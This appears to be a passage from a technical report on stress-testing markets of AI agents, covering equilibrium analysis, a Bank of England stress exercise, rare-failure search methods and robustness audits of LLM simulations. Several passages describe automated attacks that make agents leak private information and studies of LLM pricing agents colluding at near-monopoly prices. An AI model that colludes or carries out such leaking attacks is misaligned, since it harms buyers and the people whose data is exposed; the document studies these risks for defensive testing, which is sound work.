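Some mixtures are unlikely to last, because companies abandon strategies that lose them money. Empirical game theory uses simulations to identify them. The tester runs each mixture, records the average payoff of every strategy in a table, and checks whether any participant could earn more by switching strategies while the others keep theirs.

The largest gain available to any participant is the mixture's regret:

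regret(s) = max over i and s′ of [ u(i, s′) − u(i, s) ]

Here u(i, s) is participant i's payoff in mixture s, and u(i, s′) is its payoff in s′, the mixture that results when only i switches strategy. If no participant can gain by switching alone, regret is zero and the mixture is a Nash equilibrium.

Wellman and colleagues illustrate the method with three bidders in a series of three auctions. Each bidder offers 30, 50 or 70 per cent of what the next item is worth to it, and the highest bidder wins and pays its own bid. They ran 10,000 simulations of each of the ten possible combinations of these strategies.

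| Bidders at 30% | Bidders at 50% | Bidders at 70% | Payoff at 30% | Payoff at 50% | Payoff at 70% |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 3 | – | – | 22.0 |
| 0 | 1 | 2 | – | 29.9 | 23.9 |
| 0 | 2 | 1 | – | 33.3 | 25.6 |
| 0 | 3 | 0 | – | 36.8 | – |
| 1 | 0 | 2 | 28.0 | – | 25.6 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 32.0 | 37.6 | 27.0 |
| 1 | 2 | 0 | 36.9 | 40.9 | – |
| 2 | 0 | 1 | 39.8 | – | 28.9 |
| 2 | 1 | 0 | 44.7 | 44.2 | – |
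| 3 | 0 | 0 | 51.5 | – | – |

If all three bid 70 per cent, each earns 22.0. A bidder that drops to 50 per cent earns 29.9, so regret is 7.9 and the mixture probably won't last. If all three bid 50 per cent, the best switch raises a bidder's payoff only from 36.8 to 36.9, which real companies might never notice. If all three bid 30 per cent, each earns 51.5, and switching would lower that to 44.2 or 28.9. This is the only one of the ten mixtures in which no bidder can gain by switching.

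It is also bad for the sellers, who receive the lowest bids. A tester who simulated only a market where everyone bids 70 per cent would miss the low prices that bidders' incentives produce.

The participants in a market of AI agents can be vendors choosing how their agents behave or customers choosing a vendor. Their payoffs should include the cost of running the model, as in *Choosing LLMs for Strategic Agent Interactions* (2026), because a cheap agent may keep its customers even if it negotiates slightly worse. Who makes the choice may matter less than it seems. *Who Is Really Playing?* (2026) proves that, in a model of a game played once, the equilibria have the same overall outcomes whether individuals choose for themselves or language models choose for large groups of them. Vendors may have more influence in real markets, where interactions are repeated.

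The tester needs only part of the table to check whether any block of customers in a given mixture would gain by switching vendors. If the four vendors have equal shares, moving one quarter of the market from one vendor to another can produce 12 other mixtures, so the tester needs only 13 of the 35.

There can also be several equilibria. *Algorithmic Collusion at Test Time* (2026) includes a payoff table, given to two decimal places, for two sellers that each choose among six configurations of a language-model pricing agent. Competitive pricing would earn each seller 0.22, and monopoly pricing 0.34. In one pairing both earned 0.31, and neither could do better by switching to another configuration. But the table also contains equilibria in which both earned only 0.23. A tester can't tell from the table which outcome the sellers would reach, so they should examine both, especially since buyers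 would pay higher prices in the first.

The table also includes only strategies the tester has thought of. If a vendor invents a more profitable one, the tester has to add it and check the mixtures again.

### The Bank of England's exercise with fifty firms

Financial regulators have already tested a system whose members keep their methods private. In its first system-wide exploratory scenario, the Bank of England (2024) asked around 50 firms how they would respond to a sudden shock to world markets over ten business days. The firms included banks, insurers, pension schemes, hedge funds and asset managers. Each received the same day-by-day account of events and the same paths for about 40 market variables, then used its own models to work out its response.

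After the first round, the Bank combined the answers, scaled them up to account for firms that had not taken part, and compared what the firms expected of one another. In the second round it made the scenario worse to reflect the firms' combined actions, with corporate bonds falling further and borrowing becoming harder, and the firms reconsidered their plans. Most banks then expected to buy at least 20 per cent fewer corporate bonds from clients than before, although a few large buyers kept the total from falling much.

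The main finding was that the firms' collective actions amplified the original shock. The firms wanted to sell about £7.5 billion of sterling corporate bonds, but banks were willing to take on only about £4 billion. Many of the sales came from pension schemes following instructions agreed in advance, whatever the price. The Bank concluded that this market could suddenly become illiquid, meaning sellers would find buyers only after a rapid fall in price.

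The exercise also exposed plans that could not all work. More than half of the fund managers counted on extra repo, a short-term loan secured on bonds, to meet urgent cash needs. Over a third of these managers had at least one fund to which no participating bank would have granted extra repo. Each bank had a sensible reason to be careful, and each fund's plan might have looked reasonable if tested separately.

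The same design could work for AI agents. The Bank had to rely on what firms said they would do, but a host could give the scenario to the real agents and record their actions. The host could also feed the agents' combined actions back to them many times instead of once, which matters because trading agents may react to each other thousands of times a day.

Speed is the bigger obstacle. The Bank launched the exercise in June 2023, used the firms' positions at the end of that October, and published the results in November 2024. By then, hedge funds had gone from net lenders to net borrowers in the repo market for UK government bonds. The Bank estimated that a similar shock, combined with a 10 per cent cut in repo lending to hedge funds, could now more than double sales of those bonds. AI vendors can update their agents many times in 17 months, so a test of AI agents would have to be largely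 automatic.

In the October 2024 speech *Engaging with the machine*, Breeden suggested that stress tests could eventually examine how firms' AI models interact. The Bank's second exercise is due to end in 2027, according to Claims Journal, so results from an exercise on AI agents probably couldn't be published before 2028.

### Separating the test from the human economy

Tomašev and colleagues use the term "sandbox economy" for a set of linked digital markets in which AI agents trade with one another. They classify these economies by origin, which can be intentional or spontaneous, and by permeability, which is how much the sandbox and the human economy affect each other. They don't put permeability on a numerical scale, but a simulation with invented money and no outside connections would be intentional and almost impermeable. In a spontaneous and fully permeable market, the agents are in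 effect taking part in the ordinary economy. The researchers expect a vast and probably permeable agent economy to emerge by accident unless people change course.

No single company controls how permeable the boundary is between the sandbox and the ordinary economy. Even if one vendor keeps its agents' trades inside the sandbox, losses can spread through another vendor that lets its agents exchange their earnings for euros. A separate currency for agents, with limits on exchanging it for ordinary money, could partly protect against this.

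Tomašev and colleagues suggest that high-risk sectors may need to test agents in an impermeable sandbox first, while low-risk sectors may not. They also argue that a completely sealed economy would be useless because it could not exchange anything with people. That objection is weaker for a test, which only has to produce information, although the tester would still need stand-ins for customers.

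Sandboxes could also remain in use after testing. In a follow-up, *Distributional AGI Safety*, Tomašev, Franklin and colleagues (2025) propose running agent markets inside sandboxes permanently, with audits, reputation systems and oversight. They are concerned that general intelligence might first emerge from a group of narrower agents working together.

### Who could run or require the tests

Financial regulators can organise such tests, but their authority is mainly over the firms that use AI agents and may not extend to the companies that supply the underlying models. The UK has a regime for suppliers whose failure could threaten the financial system, but as of December 2025 the Treasury had not designated any company under it, according to Breeden's April letter. The regime also concerns failures and disruptions of a supplier's service, so it seems poorly suited to the risk that thousands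 of copies of a properly working model sell the same share at the same time.

A platform could require vendors to take part in a test before their agents may trade on it. Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions already restrict third-party agents' access to customer accounts. But a platform that sells its own agent might design a test that favours it. Independent evaluators have a different conflict of interest if the vendors pay them. Dave and colleagues note that evaluators have proposed minimum conditions for independent work, which cover access to models, payment that depends on the outcome, and when an evaluator should step aside.

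Vendors will worry about trade secrets even if nobody sees their prompts. A rival that can negotiate with an agent thousands of times may learn the lowest price the agent will accept. The host can reduce this risk by giving each vendor only the overall results and the records of its own agent's failures. With four vendors, though, even overall results may reveal a good deal about the other three.

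Competitors that share their pricing plans may be breaking competition law. A neutral host can keep those plans separate, but publishing the payoff table could still be dangerous, because if it shows that two pricing agents earn nearly monopoly profits together, sellers could learn from it which agents to buy. It would be safer to give that table only to the competition authority.

Liability may be the hardest problem. The Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee has identified open questions about who is accountable, and who should pay compensation, when automated transactions cause harm. Suppose a test shows that prices collapse once vendor A's agents control half the market. No single agent is defective, and vendor A may not know its market share. But there is now a record that vendor A was warned, which a court could later hold against it. Without some legal protection for vendors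 that take part in tests and act on the results, many will probably decline to participate.

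## Searching for rare failures

Even with the right agents in the right proportions, a tester can run a simulation hundreds of times without seeing a failure that will later happen in deployment. A failure that occurs in one run out of 100,000 probably won't appear in 500. To find such failures, the tester can run the simulation far more times or use a search algorithm to steer it towards them.

### What a clean record rules out

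Suppose each run has the same probability p of failing, independently of the others. The chance of n runs without a failure is then (1 − p)^n. To find the highest failure rate that is still plausible, statisticians usually look for the p at which this chance has dropped to 5 per cent:

(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p ≈ 3/n

The approximation works because ln(0.05) is about −3 and ln(1 − p) is close to −p when p is small. After 1,000 clean runs, the tester can be 95 per cent confident that the failure rate is below 3 in 1,000. Ruling out a rate above 1 in 100,000 takes about 300,000 clean runs. At WolfSociety's prices, simulating 1,000 agents for a month costs roughly 70 to 150 dollars, so 300,000 such runs would cost 21 to 45 million dollars.

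*Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the 3/n rule to surgeons, some of whom were reporting no deaths from new keyhole operations. The rule needs more than 30 cases, and simulations of AI agents often have fewer. *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) ran a simulated market five times with each of three sets of instructions. Agents colluded in one run with the first set, none with the second and three with the third. By the exact formula, the second set's true rate of collusion could still be as high as 45 per cent.

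A rare failure matters more when it has more chances to happen. If a market has a 1 in 100,000 chance of failing each day, it would fail about once in 274 years, but a platform with 1,000 separate markets like it would have a failure about every 100 days.

### Adaptive stress testing

*Adaptive Stress Testing* (Lee, Mengshoel and colleagues, 2018) uses an algorithm to choose the disturbances in a simulation, meaning the parts of the environment that the simulator would otherwise leave to chance, such as the wind or another driver's manoeuvres. The algorithm treats the system under test as a black box, so the tester does not need to know how that system works inside.

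Almost any system fails if its surroundings are hostile enough. A self-driving car, for example, cannot avoid an oncoming driver who swerves into its lane at the last moment. The method therefore looks for the most likely failure, which requires assigning a probability to every disturbance.

At each step, the algorithm picks a disturbance x in the current situation s, the simulator moves forward, and the algorithm receives a reward:

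- ln p(x | s) at every step before the end, where p(x | s) is the probability of that disturbance
- R, a large fixed reward, if the run ends in a failure
- −d if the run ends without a failure, where d is the miss distance, a measure of how far the run was from failing

Adding logarithms is equivalent to multiplying probabilities, so among the runs that fail, the most likely one has the highest total.

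As an example, each run simulates the fifty kettle sellers for three weeks. In any week, demand is normal (probability 0.90), demand slumps (0.09), or the website goes down (0.01). A run fails if at least ten shops end up selling below cost. R is 100, and d is the number of additional shops that would have to sell below cost to reach ten.

| Disturbances | Shops below cost | Probability | Sum of logarithms | Final reward | Total |
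|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Normal, normal, normal | 1 | 0.729 | −0.3 | −9 | −9.3 |
| Slump, normal, normal | 6 | 0.0729 | −2.6 | −4 | −6.6 |
| Outage, outage, normal | 12 | 0.00009 | −9.3 | +100 | 90.7 |
| Slump, slump, normal | 11 | 0.00729 | −4.9 | +100 | 95.1 |

The run with one slump doesn't fail, but it scores higher than the quiet run, so the algorithm learns that slumps lead towards failure. Two slumps score highest because they are 81 times as likely as two outages.

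This example has only 27 possible sequences, so a tester could try them all. For longer simulations, Lee and colleagues use Monte Carlo tree search, which builds a tree of disturbance sequences. In each run, the algorithm chooses branches based on their past rewards plus a bonus for those it has rarely tried. It then adds a new branch, finishes the run with random disturbances and updates its reward estimates for the branches it used. At the end, it returns the highest-scoring sequence it found.

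The algorithm has to return to earlier points in a run to try different disturbances. Lee and colleagues could not save the state of the software they tested, so their algorithm chose a random seed for each step instead of choosing the disturbance directly. Replaying the same seeds from the start brought the simulator back to the same point.

### Near-collisions with ACAS X

The software was a prototype of ACAS X, which tells pilots to climb or descend when aircraft get too close. The standards body RTCA accepted ACAS X in 2018 as the successor to TCAS. Lee and colleagues counted a run as a failure if two aircraft came within 500 feet of each other horizontally and 100 feet vertically.

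In simulated encounters between two aircraft, the starting positions and the pilots' likely manoeuvres came from a statistical model based on radar data from US airspace. The simulated pilots always obeyed ACAS X, five seconds after the first instruction and three seconds after later ones. The search controlled how they flew the rest of the time.

With two aircraft, the search ran 2,000 iterations from each of 100 starting situations and found a near-collision from 18 of them. With three aircraft heading for the same point, it ran 1,000 iterations from each of 100 situations and found one from 25. In a separate comparison with two aircraft, random simulation found none in the same computing time as the search.

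Some failures depended on unlucky timing. In one case, two aircraft passed through each other's altitude during the pilots' five-second delay, so the pilot who had been told to climb started climbing from below the other aircraft.

A failure involving three aircraft is closer to what can go wrong among AI agents. ACAS X coordinates aircraft in pairs, so that one climbs while the other descends. An aircraft that receives conflicting messages from two others normally stays level and lets them fly around it. In rare cases, all three received conflicting messages, and ACAS X told them all to climb at the same rate, which kept them at similar heights as they converged. A test with two aircraft could not have revealed this problem, which the developers already knew about and were working on.

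Lee and colleagues also ran ACAS X and TCAS side by side on the same seeds and rewarded the search for making one fail while the other stayed safe. From 2,700 starting situations, the search found 28 near-collisions that happened only with ACAS X and 39 that happened only with TCAS. Before updating an agent, a company could use the same method to look for failures that the old version avoids.

When a search finds no failure, the tester can't tell whether none exists or the algorithm missed it. Search methods also tend to settle on a single failure, such as the most likely or most severe, and leave others unexplored, according to *Failure Probability Estimation for Black-Box Autonomous Systems using State-Dependent Importance Sampling Proposals* (2024). Starting searches from many different situations, as Lee and colleagues did, reduces this tendency.

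### From finding a failure to estimating its probability

The 18 per cent is the share of starting situations in which the search succeeded, and is a poor measure of how often aircraft nearly collide. Lee and colleagues cite a separate study of almost six million simulated encounters, in which the probability of a near-collision was about 1 in 5,700 with a later ACAS X prototype and 1 in 4,600 with TCAS.

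*A Survey of Algorithms for Black-Box Safety Validation of Cyber-Physical Systems* (Corso, Moss and colleagues, 2020) treats finding a failure, finding the most likely failure and estimating the probability of failure as separate tasks. The probability of failure has to include every way the system can fail. In the kettle market, the sequence "slump, slump, normal" has a probability of 0.7 per cent. If two slumps in any order cause a failure, the three possible sequences have a combined probability of 2.2 per cent, before counting outages or a third slump.

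Importance sampling estimates this total by making dangerous conditions more common in the simulation and correcting for the change afterwards. If p(x) is the real probability of the disturbances in a run and q(x) is their probability in the altered simulation, each failure counts with weight p(x)/q(x):

estimated failure rate = (sum of the weights of all failed runs) / (number of runs)

Suppose a payment outage happens in 1 month out of 1,000, and the market fails in 20 per cent of months with an outage but never otherwise. The failure rate is 0.001 × 0.2 = 0.0002, or 1 month in 5,000. A tester who simulates 1,000 months with outages occurring at their usual rate has an 82 per cent chance of seeing no failures.

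The tester instead puts an outage in half of the runs. About 500 of the 1,000 runs then have an outage, and about 100 of those fail. Each failure has a weight of 0.001/0.5 = 0.002, so the estimate is 100 × 0.002 / 1,000 = 0.0002, which is correct. Random variation would typically change the estimate by only about 10 per cent.

This works well only if the altered simulation covers all the important ways to fail. Suppose a false rumour also brings down the market in 1 month out of 1,000, but the tester's changes have made that rumour a hundred times rarer. About 99 per cent of tests with 1,000 runs will miss it. In most of the others it will appear once, with a weight of 100, and add 10 percentage points to the estimated failure rate instead of 0.1. *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment* (2026) describes this problem, which it calls under-coverage, in estimates of rare language-model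 failures.

### Splitting

Another method, multilevel splitting, breaks a rare failure into several less rare steps. The tester chooses intermediate levels of danger, saves the runs that reach the first level, and starts new runs from those saved states. The product of the success rates at each level gives the probability of failure:

P(failure) = P₁ × P₂ × … × Pₖ

In the kettle market, the levels could be four, seven and ten shops selling below cost. Suppose 100 out of 1,000 runs reach four shops. The tester starts 1,000 new runs from copies of those 100 states, and 50 reach seven. Of another 1,000 runs started from copies of those 50 states, 20 reach ten. The estimate is 0.10 × 0.05 × 0.02 = 0.0001, or 1 in 10,000. Ordinary simulation would need about 200,000 runs to produce 20 failures.

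The 20 failures may all descend from one or two early runs, so they are weaker evidence than 20 independent failures. Repeating the whole procedure shows how much the estimate varies. Corso and colleagues describe a version that randomly changes whole sequences of disturbances instead of restarting from saved states. It can set the levels automatically by keeping the most dangerous runs, as a fixed share of the total, each time.

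*SCARCE* (2026) compares a splitting method with ordinary random sampling for a failure rate of 1 in 100,000. Splitting needs roughly 100,000 samples, while ordinary sampling needs roughly 10 million because measuring a rate accurately takes many more runs than ruling it out. But even 100,000 full runs of a market with 1,000 agents would cost about $7 million to $15 million at WolfSociety's prices.

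Splitting also depends on a good measure of how close a run is to failure. In Granovetter's crowd, one extra person can make the difference between a single rioter and a full riot, so counting rioters early gives little warning. A similar problem arises with attempts to make a chatbot break its safety rules, because these attempts have no natural score for closeness to success. SCARCE learns a measure from the data, so no expert has to choose one, but the learned measure may still miss a sudden kind of failure.

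### When nobody knows how likely a disturbance is

For a population of language-model agents, the disturbances could be misleading messages, sudden changes in demand, or hostile participants. Reid and colleagues also suggest communication failures, broken tools, and a malfunctioning agent. A search algorithm can choose among these as it chose the pilots' manoeuvres.

Returning to an earlier point in a run is difficult because a language model's answers vary, so replaying the seeds may not recreate the earlier situation. The tester can instead save the whole simulated world, including every agent's memory and unread messages, and continue from copies, as BazaarBench (Wang et al.) did. The variation in answers helps with splitting, which needs copies of the same state to develop differently.

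Estimating the probabilities is a more serious problem. Lee and colleagues had a model of how pilots fly, based on a large amount of radar data. A platform may have years of records on outages and demand, but none on how other companies' future agents will behave. Hostile participants are even harder to predict, because they choose whatever works. If an attack becomes profitable, its past frequency is a poor guide to its future frequency.

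A language model can calculate the probability that it would write a given message, but this is not the probability that a customer or rival agent would send it. A tester who used the model's probability in the reward function would find the most typical-sounding failure, which may not be the most likely one.

When the probability of a disturbance is unknown, it is safer to report only how often the system fails once the disturbance has happened. In the outage example, the market fails in 20 per cent of months with an outage. For outages to cause failure in fewer than 1 month in 100,000, they must happen in fewer than 1 month in 20,000. The platform's engineers may not know the exact frequency, but they can probably say whether outages are that rare. SCARCE similarly estimates the risk for a given share of hostile users.

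For the search, the tester can replace the probability with a limit on what goes wrong, such as one outage and three hostile agents per run. The tester then searches for the worst failure within that limit, and people judge afterwards whether it is plausible. This judgement is subjective, but so is a made-up probability, which also looks more precise than it is.

The agents' own randomness is easier to handle, because a language model has a definite probability of giving each possible answer to a fixed prompt. Several studies have used this. *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models* (2026) applies an idea similar to splitting, using more of its samples to continue partly written answers that seem to be heading towards the rare behaviour. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses splitting itself, and its method produces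 fewer false estimates of zero than the methods it was compared with.

These methods would be much harder to apply to a whole population, because each agent's answer becomes part of another's prompt. Importance sampling multiplies the weights of all the messages in a run. If the altered simulation made each of 1,000 messages 1 per cent more likely, the run's weight would fall to about 1/21,000. Small differences between runs can therefore produce enormous differences in weight, and a few runs can dominate the estimate.

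### Automated searches among language-model agents

Searches that only try to find failures don't need probabilities. *FLARE* (Hui, Li and colleagues, 2026) uses fuzzing, an old software-testing method that makes many random changes and keeps those that lead to new behaviour. The tool reads an application's code and lists what each agent should do and the orders in which the agents may act. It then changes one agent's model or the randomness of its answers, and sometimes the speaking order. It is more likely to reuse changes that produce behaviour not yet seen in the tests.

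The tool does not change the user's request, because a different request would have a different correct result. After each test, one language-model agent compares the log with the list of expected behaviours, and a second agent checks the first one's findings.

In 16 open-source applications, the tool found at least 56 failures specific to multi-agent systems, while three existing testing tools found only 2 to 6 crashes. The comparison is somewhat uneven, because those tools were not built to detect agents that do the wrong thing without crashing. The failures can be serious. In a video-making application, one agent had to make the video and then end the job, but the settings did not let any agent speak twice in a row, so the agents finished the video and then kept talking in a loop.

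The applications had at most 550 lines of code, far fewer than a market platform would have. The tool covered 96.9 per cent of the allowed sequences of agents, but this figure doesn't measure how often the applications fail, and it leaves out sequences that nobody thought to list.

Other searches look for weak combinations of agents, because an agent that seems harmless when compromised alone may be dangerous together with another. *MAStrike* (2026) estimates how much each agent contributes to a successful attack when an attacker controls several at once. It uses the Shapley value, which averages the increase in the attack's success when an agent is added to each possible group of compromised agents.

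A search can also produce hundreds of failures with only a few causes. *ProbeAgent* (2026) groups failures by cause and uses the explanations to design further tests. It collected 1,244 explained failures across 22 configurations of individual agents and wrote 536 descriptions of failure types. The same approach could help with populations of agents, although failures that arise from interactions between agents may be harder to trace to one cause.

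In *Searching for Privacy Risks in LLM Agents via Simulation*, Zhang and Yang (2025) searched for ways to make one agent reveal private information to another. A language model read records of earlier conversations and rewrote the attacking agent's instructions to make them more effective. Thirty searches ran in parallel and shared their best discoveries. Zhang and Yang then used a similar search to improve the defending agent's instructions, and repeated both steps.

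They measured the result with a score that is 0 per cent if nothing leaks and rises the sooner information gets out.

| Stage | Average leak score |
|---|---|
| Original attack and defence | 3.4% |
| First improved attack | 76.0% |
| First improved defence | 2.5% |
| Second improved attack | 42.2% |
| Second improved defence | 7.1% |

These scores come from five scenarios the researchers chose because little leaked at first. In 100 other scenarios, an adapted version of the first improved attack raised the score less sharply, from 31.2 to 49.4 per cent. The second kind of attack succeeded in three of five attempts on a newer model with a real email account.

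Each attack search took about 400 runs per scenario. The same number of runs in a market of 1,000 agents would cost roughly $28,000 to $60,000 at WolfSociety's prices, which many companies could afford. But the conversations in these searches involved only three agents, and a larger market may need a longer search because far more can go wrong.

As with the scammer bots in Facebook's WW, the attacker has to search again after every fix. The first improved defence stopped nearly all the known attacks, but the next search found attacks that broke it.

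## Checking whether results repeat and what they depend on

A failure in a simulation may be a fluke of one run or a side effect of a prompt's wording. Testers therefore need to know whether they can repeat a run exactly, and whether the result holds across random seeds and under reasonable changes to the design.

A result can hold across seeds and still depend on the design, which running more seeds would not reveal. In the simulated AI industry that Dave and colleagues built, making benchmarks private widened the gap between scores and user satisfaction on three of 13 benchmarks. With rule-based agents, this happened in at least 96 per cent of runs. But when the industry started with a different set of benchmarks, the gap never widened on two of the three.

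### Why the same prompt can give different answers

A language model writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time, choosing among candidates with different probabilities. A setting called temperature controls how random the choice is. At temperature zero the model always takes the most probable token, so the same prompt should produce the same answer, but with hosted models it often doesn't.

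*Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference*, published by the AI company Thinking Machines Lab in September 2025, traces differences between repeated runs mainly to how busy the server is. Computers round their results, so the order in which they add numbers can change the total. If a computer keeps three significant digits, (1,000 + 4) + 4 gives 1,000, because it rounds 1,004 down each time, while 1,000 + (4 + 4) gives 1,010. A server processes several users' requests together in a batch, and the batch's size can change the order of the additions. When two tokens are almost equally probable, rounding can determine which one the model picks, and the rest of the answer may then differ.

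The company sent the request "Tell me about Richard Feynman" to an open-weight Qwen model 1,000 times at temperature zero and got 80 different answers. All 1,000 responses were identical for the first 102 tokens. Then 992 gave the physicist's birthplace as Queens, New York, and eight as New York City. After the engineers made the calculations independent of batch size, all 1,000 responses were the same. In a speed test with a smaller model, the change raised the running time from 26 to 42 seconds.

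*Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (2026) describes an alternative that checks and redoes only the requests that must be repeatable. This would save little in a simulation where every request must be repeatable. Fixing the random seed is not enough to make results repeatable, because a seed controls the random choice of tokens but not the rounding (*The Token Not Taken*, 2026).

In an ecosystem simulation, agents' outputs become part of other agents' prompts, so changing one word can make two runs drift far apart. Testers who don't control the server can store every answer and replay the run to trace how a failure developed. But if they change a message, the stored answers after it may no longer fit.

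### When the vendor retires the model

If a vendor withdraws a closed model, nobody outside the company can repeat the run. Wolfrath, Conroy and colleagues (2026), in *Model Retirement Creates Reproducibility Risk in Biomedical AI Publications*, examined 5,242 papers that used at least one of the 50 most common models. They counted each model in each paper separately, and in 42 per cent of cases the vendor had retired the model before publication or was due to do so within two years. Anthropic retired Claude Sonnet 3.5 after 16 months, and a third of the 172 papers that used it came out after its retirement. A vendor may also change a model without renaming it, which these figures don't capture.

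Providers withdraw some models much sooner. A provider stopped serving four of the eight model variants tested in *How Reproducible Are Evaluation Conclusions?* (2026) a month after the researchers measured them. One of the four was Gemma 3 12B, whose weights are public, so people with suitable hardware can still run it.

Retiring a model can also spoil a simulation without stopping it. According to *When the Model Retires* (2026), some applications caught the resulting error and passed it on as if the model had written it. In a simulated market, other agents might mistake that error for a reply to their offer.

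### How many runs are enough

Exact repetition matters less for estimating how often a failure happens, since that requires many different runs anyway. If the true failure rate is p and the tester makes n independent runs, the measured rate typically misses the true one by about one standard error:

SE = √( p(1 − p) / n )

If a simulated market collapses in half of all runs, the standard error of the estimated collapse rate is about 22 percentage points with 5 runs, 9 with 30, and 5 with 100. Halving the error takes four times as many runs. With 5 runs, there is a 19 per cent chance of seeing at most one collapse, which could make the market look fairly stable.

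Comparisons between conditions are even less certain. With 30 runs in each of two conditions, the difference between their failure rates has a standard error of about 13 percentage points, so a tester could easily miss a rise from 50 to 60 per cent. Magentic Marketplace and the main trading experiment used five runs per condition, which is enough to detect only large or very consistent effects.

The number of runs matters here, rather than the number of agents, because agents that react to each other don't provide independent results. Testers can learn more from each run by comparing pairs of runs that use the same random seed, one with the change being tested and one without it, as in ABIDES. This removes some of the variation unrelated to the change.

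### One persona in three formats

Extra runs don't help if the result depends on an arbitrary choice by the designer. *Stop Drawing Scientific Claims from LLM Social Simulations Without Robustness Audits* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) measured how large this problem can be in the repeated Prisoner's Dilemma. In each of 10 rounds, two players simultaneously choose to cooperate or defect. Each gets 3 points if both cooperate and 1 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector gets 5 and the other gets nothing. The researchers ran each condition 30 times.

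Every agent had a persona, a short description of its role, which cast it as a strategic participant that wanted to maximise its long-term payoff and looked for patterns to exploit. The researchers wrote this persona as a paragraph, a bulleted list and a table. When two copies of GPT-5.2 played each other, they cooperated 76 percentage points less often with the list than with the paragraph. The drop was about 77 points for Claude Haiku 4.5, 36 for Gemini 2.5 Flash and only 1 for DeepSeek V3.2.

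The same researchers extended the work in October. *The Butterfly Effect in LLM Social Simulations* (Ye, Cao and colleagues, 2026) reports that GPT-5.2 cooperated 98.2 per cent of the time with the paragraph and 23.0 per cent with the list. The researchers also compared games between two copies of a model with games against four fixed strategies, such as always cooperating or copying the opponent's last move. The table gives the size of the change in cooperation in percentage points. For games against fixed strategies, it gives the average over all four.

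| Model | Paragraph or list, fixed opponents | Paragraph or list, two copies | Paragraph or table, fixed opponents | Paragraph or table, two copies |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.2 | 27.1 | 75.2 | 58.9 | 1.2 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 31.5 | 77.7 | 42.9 | 14.3 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 7.0 | 35.7 | 7.4 | 36.0 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 10.1 | 1.3 | 5.5 | 7.7 |

Testing one agent against fixed opponents would therefore have overstated the effect of one format change and understated the effect of another. For GPT-5.2, switching from a paragraph to a table mattered a great deal against fixed opponents but hardly at all when two copies of the model faced each other. Switching to a list mattered most between copies.

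The paragraph and the list differ slightly in wording, which could affect the comparison between them. But the list and the table contain almost exactly the same phrases, and GPT-5.2 still cooperated 74 points more often with the table. A more serious concern is that the software counts an unreadable answer as a defection after one retry, so a format that produced more unreadable answers would make agents seem less cooperative. The researchers logged whether each answer was readable, so others can check whether this happened.

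Other changes had less effect. Describing the same choices in moral terms raised GPT-5.2's cooperation by 19 points in the October study. Changing how the agents saw the game's history moved it by at most 6 points.

### A network of 100 agents

The second experiment simulated a social network in which 100 agents discussed the regulation of AI for 15 rounds. Each agent had a fixed opinion, saw only its neighbours' posts, and could post, repost, reply or stay silent. To measure echo chambers, Ye and colleagues calculated the share of reposts and replies that went to agents on the same side. These are the May results for GPT-5.2:

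| Change | Share of interactions within the same side |
|---|---|
| Slightly more links between like-minded agents at the start | Rose from 46% to 54% |
| Supporters of regulation in the best-connected positions, instead of opponents | Rose from 69% to 76% |
| Ten posts in each agent's feed instead of five | Rose from 54% to 57% |
| Memory of four rounds instead of two | No significant change |
| A 50% chance of being active in each round instead of 30% | No significant change |

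Some of these findings did not repeat in the October study. Activity now had a significant effect in all four models, while a longer feed made almost no difference for GPT-5.2. The study compared runs in pairs, which makes small effects easier to detect. This may explain the result for activity, but it doesn't explain why the effect of the feed shrank. The researchers had already warned that finding no significant effect from a change does not prove robustness.

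The October study also tested persona format in the network. When GPT-5.2's persona changed from bullets to prose, the agents chose the same type of action 99.7 per cent of the time, but chose the same target to answer or repost only 55 per cent of the time. A tester who logged only the type of action would have missed nearly all of the format's effect.

### An audit for simulations

Ye and colleagues separate changes to the simulated system, such as a different model or network, from changes to how the same system is presented to the agents, such as the order of the instructions. They propose an audit in five steps, which would look like this for the kettle market:

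1. State the claim and what has to remain true, for example that a slump in demand makes a price war more likely.
2. List the settings to vary, and decide which are part of the claim. The depth of the slump is, but the layout of the sellers' instructions isn't.
3. Before seeing any results, choose the alternatives, the models, the number of runs and the amount of change that would overturn the claim.
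4. Report the size and uncertainty of every effect.
5. Limit the conclusion to what survived.

The claim is robust if it holds under every change in an adequate audit. If it holds only for deep slumps, it is limited in scope. If it fails when someone turns the instructions into a list, it is sensitive to implementation. The researchers put the claim that GPT-5.2 agents cooperate reliably in this category. If there are too few tests or runs to tell, the audit is inconclusive.

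In the main runs, the agent under test keeps its deployment prompt and only the stand-ins' prompts vary. The company can reformat the agent's own prompt in a few extra runs to see what a later edit might do.

Ye and colleagues agree that every research method is sensitive to the researcher's choices, but they point out that other fields have developed routines for dealing with this. Social scientists, for example, repeat an analysis under many defensible sets of choices. Simulations with language models need such a routine even more, because a prompt can be worded in so many ways and nobody can tell in advance which wording will affect the results.

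The other objection is cost. Testing three persona formats on four models, with 30 runs of each combination, takes 360 runs, or roughly $25,000 to $54,000 at WolfSociety's prices for 1,000 agents. Ye and colleagues answer that the audit should match the claim, from a modest one for finding possible failures to the strictest for advising on policy. They suggest starting with the settings most likely to affect the claim and reporting which ones remain untested. This is sensible, but it relies on testers correctly guessing which settings matter, and few would have guessed that using bullet points could change the results.

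### Settings that matter only together

Most sensitivity analyses change one setting at a time from a standard configuration. This can miss interactions, in which two changes have an effect only in combination. Suppose the kettle sellers' programs can update prices daily or hourly, and their instructions can be to protect the profit margin or to undercut the cheapest rival. The market fails at these rates:

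| Instructions | Daily updates | Hourly updates |
|---|---|---|
| Protect the margin | 0% | 0% |
| Undercut the cheapest rival | 0% | 80% |

A tester who starts with daily updates and protected margins and changes one setting at a time never sees a failure, and wrongly concludes that neither setting matters. The persona results could mislead in a similar way, because a tester who started with DeepSeek V3.2 and changed only the paragraph to a list would have seen almost no effect.

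Variance-based sensitivity analysis varies all the settings across their whole range and works out how much of the variation in the result comes from each. The first-order Sobol index of a setting Xᵢ is:

Sᵢ = Var( E[Y | Xᵢ] ) / Var(Y)

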